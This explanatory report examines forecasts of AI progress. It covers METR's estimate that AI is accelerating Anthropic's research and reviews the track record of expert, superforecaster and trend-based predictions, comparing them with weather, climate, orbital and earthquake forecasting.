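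METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but readers can't check this figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

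The estimated acceleration depends on how the analyst treats the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices, and came to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, finds that the data also fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

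Naam contrasts the benchmarks with OpenAI and Google figures on everyday work. Anthropic has not released equally detailed data on such work. The benchmarks and the everyday-work figures may both be accurate, with rapid progress on tidy tasks and slower progress on messy ones. Messy tasks also matter for the feedback loop, because AI research includes many of them.

A doubling of the overall pace would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it:

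1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on the efficiency of the software. Because training compute did not speed up, software has to account for the whole change. If it supplied half of the earlier growth, it must now improve three times as fast, and if it supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra allows for two to three.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two are equally important and have an elasticity of 1, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
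3. Faster progress uses up ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace. This brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

The elasticity is also a guess, and it greatly affects the answer. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes about six times as much labour if the elasticity is 1, and about 30 times as much if it is 0.61. At 0.61, no amount of labour could triple the pace.

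Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure is close to Cotra's but adds little support for it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

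A faster pace also doesn't show that progress will go on accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate questions and divides the feedback loop into three links:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** This link now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate rise in Anthropic's index brought a large rise in useful labour.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any gain. It doesn't rule out a shortage later, which he always found more plausible.
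- **From more effort to better AI.** Reinforcement learning may have made progress easier for a while, so some of the acceleration may reflect higher returns to research instead of more research.

Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is probably closer than he had thought. He only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of runaway progress after that point.

The AI Futures Project responded more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. They also put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In July, by contrast, the group had estimated in an update to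 *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace.

To revise their forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model and discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The remaining runs had a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Filtering simulations is a standard way to update a forecast after a surprise, and it works if the model was right and its inputs were wrong. If the model left out something important, the few runs that happened to match November's figure may predict 2027 poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had missed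 the acceleration but could not reach a firm conclusion.

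## How well have these methods predicted AI?

Most forecasts of human-level AI are for dates still in the future, so nobody can judge their accuracy yet. The evidence comes from older predictions whose dates have passed and from short-range forecasts made since 2021, mostly about test scores and revenue.

### Predictions before 2012

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, had found them by searching online. Armstrong and Sotala used the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. More than a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

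The collection is weak evidence about what people believed because, as MIRI points out, someone who expects AI soon is more likely to publish a prediction than someone who thinks it is far off. Few of the predictions came with probabilities, so researchers can't check their calibration. Armstrong and Sotala had a more general reason to distrust the predictions, since research on expertise suggests that experts do badly at tasks where they get no feedback and the situation keeps changing.

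A 1973 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie had a more representative sample. Respondents most often chose "more than 50 years" as the time until computers would show adult human intelligence. By the usual view they were right, but their answer set no upper limit on how long it would take.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes most of the procedure, which had four stages:

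1. Each participant forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and forecast again.
4. Each mixed team read another team's arguments, and its members gave their final forecasts.

The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions that closed in 2024 or 2030. For later dates, it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. This gives forecasters a reason to take distant questions seriously, but the forecasts they agree on may still be wrong.

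The two sides disagreed most about AI. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives their median answers:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the first "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| AGI exists by 2100 | 75% | 87% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would decide whether AGI existed. Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the questions about AGI.

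Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, despite the prizes. The superforecasters' dates for advanced AI became more alike, with their standard deviation falling by 38 percent, while the standard deviation of the AI experts' dates rose by 35 percent. In a group of nine, one or two people could cause a change of that size.

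The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote its figures showing that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

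Superforecasters' long-range answers weren't consistent with one another either. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI a 13 percent chance of arriving by 2070, although they had earlier given it a 20.5 percent chance by 2050. The two questions defined AGI differently, and the survey's definition required AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the economy as much as that would.

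### The questions that have resolved

By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
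| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts did better on all four, but the Olympiad result badly surprised both groups. If it is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts get 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

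Climate experts, by contrast, predicted progress in climate technology less accurately than superforecasters did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' estimates were further off. AI and climate experts both expected faster progress in their fields than superforecasters did, so the AI experts may have been more accurate partly because they were optimistic about their own subject. Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

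### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasters have predicted AI test scores in organised contests since 2021, when the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from the website Hypermind. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the coming year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the answers. The table combines the two:

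| Test | Forecast for | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
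| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for 2025 were much closer to the actual results than those for 2022. One reason is that half of the 2025 respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, so they were unlikely to underestimate progress as the superforecasters had.

The forecasters also benefited from the survey's timing. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that the survey ran from 30 November to 20 January, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. AI Digest found that this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Much of the apparent accuracy on FrontierMath therefore came from people who already knew o3's score when they answered.

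The same respondents did worse on events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

### Todd's scoring and its rivals

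The widest informal scoring is by the writer Benjamin Todd. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic and AI experts as better but still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they promised within six months usually took six to 18. Some of his examples come from the institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025:

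| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
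| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The result Todd gives for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the 33 percent mentioned earlier for GPT-5.2 on one set of problems, but both figures are above his forecast. The largest miss is in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered that survey in December 2024, and less than two years later, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

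Todd chose the questions himself and scored them in October 2026, before some had closed. That timing favours his conclusion, because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its deadline, while one that is too high can't. His own forecast of $225 billion in AI company revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

Other reviews have found forecasts too optimistic. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their AI 2027 scenario in February 2026, they estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75 percent. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the scenario. These results are compatible with Todd's finding because AI 2027 described much faster progress than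 most people expected, so progress can be slower than the scenario and still faster than superforecasters predicted.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent people more harshly. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by August 2026, only an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true on time. The misses include statements by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic about 2025. However, five is a tiny sample, and the anonymous site picks the most attention-getting predictions. It also counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, whereas by Todd's standard it would be nearly right.

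Ajeya Cotra has published mixed results for her own forecasts. She came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, but she writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. For 2026, she named five tasks that she gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing by December, and five harder ones that she gave a 20 percent chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August post on the blog, reports that AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably produced research worthy of a top mathematics journal but could not yet organise a wedding.

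Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she predicted. But one of the five events she gave a 20 percent chance had happened, which by a simple count is what a calibrated forecaster should expect. The easier tasks still had four months to go.

### Did extrapolation beat judgement?

In the XPT, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to narrowly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. However, this comparison combines all 38 questions. The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, but assuming no change would have forecast AI test scores very badly.

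The Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events. GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in about a year and a quarter. *How well can large language models predict the future?* therefore projected parity for late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute reports that, asked on a podcast when models would match superforecasters, the forecaster Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two.

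In July 2026, the institute judged that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. The trend line and Cowen were about right, and Silver was far off. The result is somewhat uncertain because superforecasters last answered the questions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done since. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

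Epoch AI thinks people underestimated progress on Cybench partly because they reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend in past scores. Todd made a subtler mistake by treating equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. When scores are low, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, so adding two points a year to a score of 10 percent greatly understates the trend.

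But extrapolation also fell short, because progress sped up. Respondents who extrapolated AI companies' revenue typically assumed that it would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew 4.8-fold.

METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, proved too slow for the same reason. At that rate, o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 would have doubled twice by February 2026, to 2 hours 40 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5 hours.

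A forecaster in early 2025 could have avoided much of this error by using only the most recent data, but could not have known that the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a sensible hedge but still underestimated the pace of progress. Extrapolation removes some of the judgement from a forecast, but the forecaster still has to choose which years of data to use.

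### Correlated questions and distant dates

Many surprises can have a single cause. When OpenAI announced o3, the best score on FrontierMath rose by 22 percentage points and the best score on SWE-bench Verified by about 17. Forecasters who did not foresee reasoning models were wrong about both, and probably about several other tests.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If the errors on n questions all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

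n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but the example shows how little a long list may add.

The XPT results show how much it matters whether questions are independent. AI experts gave each of the four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, the product of these ratios. If all four outcomes followed from one unexpected advance in language models, the evidence would favour the experts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between, since a medal in mathematics needed advances that good answers about long texts did not.

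Short-range results can still expose faults in a forecaster's reasoning. Someone who gave an outcome a 2 percent chance and saw it happen should doubt the reasoning behind that number, especially if the same reasoning produced other low probabilities. Repeated errors in one direction are also a reason to adjust the next short-range forecast. But short-range errors are weak evidence about forecasts for 2050. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

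Researchers have found little connection between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-range beliefs. XPT participants who did best on the resolved questions held much the same range of views on existential risk as those who did worst. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. A forecaster can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about how much those scores matter. Similarly, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the biological anchors model's premises held up well but the date it predicted was about twenty years too late.

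Even decades of accuracy may not show that a forecast will hold once the behaviour behind it changes. *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) describes a population forecast from 1960. Three researchers fitted a curve whose doubling time kept shrinking, like the faster-than-exponential curves in some AI models, and which became infinite on 13 November 2026. It implied 5.0 billion people in 1990, close to the real number. It implied 26.6 billion for 2020, but the real number was less than a third of that because families had chosen to have fewer children as they grew richer.

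More of the XPT's questions close in 2030, including whether Bostrom says that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 1 percent. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he says so, but it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't, which is almost no evidence.

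## How does forecasting technology differ from forecasting physical systems?

AI forecasters borrowed the Brier score from meteorology, but they lack meteorologists' equations for how air moves and the daily results that show whether a forecast was right. Some forecasters of physical systems lack these advantages too. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, while seismologists can't say whether a large earthquake will strike Tokyo next week. How much forecasting technology differs from forecasting physical systems therefore depends on the physical system.

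### Planetary orbits

If astronomers know where the planets are and how fast they are moving, they can use Newton's laws of motion and gravity to calculate in small steps where the planets will be later. In 1758 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues calculated by hand that Halley's comet would next pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. It did so on 13 March, a month earlier than predicted, after an orbit of 76 years.

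Errors grow even in forecasts of planetary orbits, but too slowly to matter for planning space missions. Calculations by the astronomer Jacques Laskar imply that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today would become 150 metres after ten million years and 150 million kilometres after 100 million years. That is the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the forecast would by then be useless.

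### Weather

Around 1900 the meteorologists Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather in the same way, by measuring the atmosphere and using physics to calculate what would happen next. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) lists the equations, which cover the motion of a fluid, the conservation of mass and energy, and the link between pressure, density and temperature in a gas. Nobody can solve them exactly, so computers divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how it changes in short time steps. By 2015 the grid had about half a billion points. The computers approximate clouds and other features too small for the grid.

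In the early 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simulation using numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places where the computer had stored six. According to the American Physical Society, Lorenz expected the difference to matter no more than a small puff of wind. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) explained that in systems that stay within limits but never settle into a repeating pattern, slightly different starting points usually lead to very different outcomes. The equations contain no randomness, so a perfect measurement would give a perfect forecast, but real measurements always contain some error.

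Suppose that the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days:

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/2)

If the initial error is 0.25°C and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 8°C, the error must double five times, which takes ten days. Halving the initial error adds two days. Extending the forecast to 20 days would require reducing the initial error by a factor of 32, to less than 0.01°C.

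By this formula, better instruments could always add another two days. Lorenz later argued that they can't, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster and then spread to larger ones. If the first halving of the error adds two days, the next adds one, the next adds half a day, and so on, then all the halvings together add no more than four days. *The coyote who found chaos* (2026), a blog post about Lorenz, reports a 1969 estimate that large weather systems can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead.

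### Why weather forecasts improved

Forecasters have been moving towards that limit for decades. Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Researchers quoted by Big Think, a science website, say a modern five-day forecast is as good as a one-day forecast was in 1980, which is about the same rate over a longer period.

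Weather forecasts improved partly because observations improved. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has more ocean and fewer weather stations, used to be clearly worse than those for the northern hemisphere. They nearly caught up after about 1999, when forecasters learned to combine satellite data with their models more effectively. Faster computers also allowed finer grids and better approximations of small-scale processes.

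Computing power also made *ensembles* possible. Forecasters run a model many times, each time with slightly different starting conditions and physical approximations. If it rains in 35 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 70 percent before any correction for known biases. The closer together the runs stay, the more confident forecasters can be about that particular week.

Meteorologists also score their forecasts worldwide every day, which helps them find the causes of mistakes. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Researchers traced the error along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they repeated the forecast and kept that region close to its real state, the error over Europe fell by about half.

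*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) describes this scoring at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre and its member states agree on the main scores, and some of its records go back to 1981. It compares its forecasts with those of other centres and with the assumption that the weather won't change. The results show that other centres had overtaken ECMWF on some short-range forecasts of conditions near the ground, and that one long-running score did not clearly improve after a major upgrade, although most others did.

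### Climate

The two-week limit applies to the weather on a particular day. *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history of climate science, cites an expert who said in 1957 that beyond a limit like this, forecasters could offer only statistics, such as the chance of frost in a given month. Climate consists of these statistics. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Madrid on 1 July 2060, but physicists can calculate how extra carbon dioxide changes the average temperature, because the gas changes how much heat escapes to space. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C. The best estimate today is about 3°C.

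Climate scientists can't work out from physics how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so they make *projections*, which are forecasts that assume a particular path of emissions. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimates of warming by the end of this century were 1.4°C with very low emissions, 2.7°C with intermediate emissions and 4.4°C with very high emissions. Those estimates differ by up to 3.0°C, while the range for the intermediate path spans 1.4°C (from 2.1 to 3.5°C), so the choice of path matters more than the remaining uncertainty about the physics. The emissions paths also depend on assumptions about the cost of solar panels and batteries, so a climate projection includes a technology forecast.

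Researchers can check a climate model separately from the emissions and other influences it assumes. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 old projections with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on climate.

AI forecasters could separate their assumptions in the same way, by stating what they expect at a given level of spending and later checking both the spending and the result. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts, partly because a government can't learn from a bare probability whether its own decisions would change the outcome. *An AI Indian Summer or Autumn Freeze*, an article from the think tank CEPA, suggests that governments could set limits as they do for warming, such as a maximum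 share of jobs displaced in a given period.

### Earthquakes

Earthquakes happen when rock that has been under growing strain suddenly slips along a fault. Seismologists broadly understand this process, but they can't measure the stress and friction at every point of a fault several kilometres underground. They have found no reliable sign that a large earthquake is about to start.

They can forecast rates, however. According to the Gutenberg–Richter law, the yearly number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude M in a region follows

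log₁₀N = a − bM

where a depends on the region and b is usually close to 1. Each step up in magnitude therefore makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. A region with ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more should have one a year of magnitude 6 or more, and one every ten years of magnitude 7 or more. If the largest ones strike independently of one another, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 95 percent, but the chance in any particular week is only about 0.2 percent.

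Six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, California, between 1857 and 1966, an average of one every 22 years. In the 1980s, seismologists forecast with 95 percent confidence that the next would come by 1993, but it came in 2004. The six earthquakes had seemed to show a regular cycle, and a trend fitted to a handful of AI models could mislead forecasters in the same way.

AI Impacts estimates that a technological trend has about a 0.1 percent chance a year of a very large jump. This is the same type of forecast as an earthquake rate, because it gives the frequency of jumps across many trends but not the date of the next jump in any one of them. Seismologists, however, can test their rates on thousands of small earthquakes.

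### Technology beside the physical cases

The table separates the cost of established technologies from AI capability because the two differ from each other almost as much as each differs from the weather.

| | Governing equations | Stable units | Repeated trials | Feedback | How error grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbits | Known | Yes | Continual | Hours to years | Negligibly in a human lifetime |
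| Weather | Known, with approximations | Yes | Daily, worldwide | Days | Multiplies, then levels off |
| Climate | Known, but emissions assumed | Yes | One planet, with a long past | Decades | Depends largely on emissions |
| Earthquakes | Partly known | Yes | Many small, few large | Decades for large ones | Rates fairly steady, single events unpredictable |
| Technology costs | None | Often | Dozens of technologies | A year or more | Accumulates as in a random walk |
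| AI capability | None | No | Few, and related | Months for tests, decades for AGI | Unknown |

Errors in cost forecasts grow much more slowly than errors in weather forecasts. By the simple random-walk formula, a ten-year forecast based on 33 yearly changes has a typical error about 3.6 times that of a one-year forecast, measured in the logarithm of cost. In the weather example, the error grew 32-fold in ten days. Cost forecasts therefore lose accuracy gradually and have no equivalent of the two-week limit on weather forecasts.

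Errors in weather forecasts stop growing once a forecast is no better than the seasonal average, which forecasters can always use instead. Technology has no such average, so the error in a random-walk forecast keeps growing the further ahead the forecast goes. The cost of solar modules in 2060 could be almost anything below today's, or even above it.

Feedback on AI forecasts can be fast, but there is less of it than for weather forecasts. In *Import AI 448*, Clark (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's remark that forecasts she made on 14 January about software engineering already felt "much too conservative" by early March, which is soon enough to correct next year's forecast. But she was reacting mainly to one measurement of one model, whereas a meteorologist would have had about fifty daily results for every region of the world by then.

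The units are a harder problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) compares measures of AI with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether a ten-point gain on a test is the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Lewis points out that if the time horizon were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

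Without a stable unit, it isn't clear what "exponential" progress in capability means. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a fairly straight line while METR's time horizon has curved sharply upwards, and Lewis argues that they are nearly the same data on different scales. Thermometers once had a similar problem, since those filled with different liquids could agree at two fixed points and disagree in between. Thermodynamics eventually supplied a scale that didn't depend on the liquid, but no theory supplies a comparable scale for intelligence.

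### A difference of kind or of degree?

People who see a difference of kind can argue that technology has no equivalent of the laws of motion. Climate scientists can calculate the effect of carbon dioxide levels higher than any ever measured, because the gas will still absorb heat in the same way. A trend in AI capability summarises what developers achieved with the money, chips and ideas they had at the time, and no law requires it to continue when those change. People can also react to a forecast, unlike a hurricane. The first arrival of AGI will also be a one-time event, so forecasters have no earlier arrivals to learn from.

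The opposite case rests on regularities that are useful for forecasting even when nobody can derive them from a mechanism. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years without knowing about gravity. Seismologists use the Gutenberg–Richter law without an agreed explanation of it. The price of solar modules fell from $256 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a fall of more than 2,000-fold after inflation. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond accept that such changes have causes specific to each technology, but their forecasts don't use those causes. They also answer the objection about one-off events. After adjusting for each technology's volatility, they could pool the forecast errors from all 53 technologies and treat them as samples from one distribution, so the forecast for solar power draws on the records of other technologies as well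 as its own.

Meteorologists no longer depend entirely on equations. In 2025 ECMWF began running a machine-learning model that had learned from past weather how the atmosphere changes. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of the physics-based model. It locates tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength. ECMWF still uses a physical model to turn observations into the training data and into each forecast's starting point. Its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) states that the centre wants to combine the two approaches rather than replace the physical one.

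These examples show that forecasters don't need to know the mechanism if they have enough repeated cases. The Babylonians had centuries of eclipse records, and ECMWF had decades of global weather data. AI forecasters have a few years of data from a few dozen leading models, many of them built by the same companies with similar methods. When they forecast prices and adoption, they can use cases from other technologies, so the difference from physical forecasting is one of degree. When they forecast the first AGI, they have neither a known mechanism nor repeated cases. This is close to a difference in kind, and better statistics won't remove it.

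### RAND's comparison with climate models

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues contrast AI forecasting with weather forecasting, where competing research groups and national agencies have refined their models for decades. They find that models that forecast AI progress from computing power are more like early climate projections or models for pandemic planning. In all three, the stakes are high, researchers don't understand the main processes well, and the relevant events are too rare to provide regular feedback.

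Like early climate modelling, AI forecasting has few rival groups to check its work, but it has less established theory to build on. The first climate modellers already knew that energy is conserved and that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Arrhenius, working without a computer, estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide to within a factor of about two of the modern figure. The biological anchors model starts from a guess about how much computation intelligence requires, and estimates of the brain's computing power alone differ by several powers of ten.

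Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI forecasting may be in what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't agree on what counts as evidence or even on the right questions. For example, an AI that surpasses people in 80 percent of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on how hard the other 20 percent are. More data alone might not settle such a dispute. They consider trends in computing power and investment much more robust signals than any specific date for AGI.

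### Is the time horizon a Keeling curve?

In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began continuously measuring carbon dioxide in the air on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The concentration has since risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 425, and his record, the Keeling curve, became one of the foundations of climate policy. Steinhardt (2026), in *Building technology to drive AI governance*, argues that AI policy needs similar measurements and that METR's time horizon is a promising one. AI that can work unsupervised for a week creates different problems from AI limited to a few minutes, so governments could use the trend to judge how soon they need to act. Steinhardt concedes that the right thing to measure is less clear for AI than for climate, where carbon dioxide was an obvious choice because scientists knew how emissions led to warming.

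Nguyen and Fithian object that the Keeling curve plots a direct measurement of a physical quantity, while METR's chart plots a statistical estimate. Under their own model, some estimates for GPT-4-era models fall outside METR's 95 percent intervals. The horizon is also meaningful only if the time a task takes humans predicts how difficult it is for AI, and they cite a 2026 study in which Matthias Mertens and colleagues found only a weak link between the two across a broad range of jobs.

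Forecasts can be scored against an estimate. Meteorologists estimate the state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a recent forecast, then use that estimate to score their earlier forecasts for that time. But their estimates are in degrees and metres, and they can check them with other instruments. Checking one measure of AI against another is less reliable. Lewis suspects that the acceleration in 2024, which appears in both the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, could partly be a shared artefact, because people design tests to distinguish between the models available at the time.

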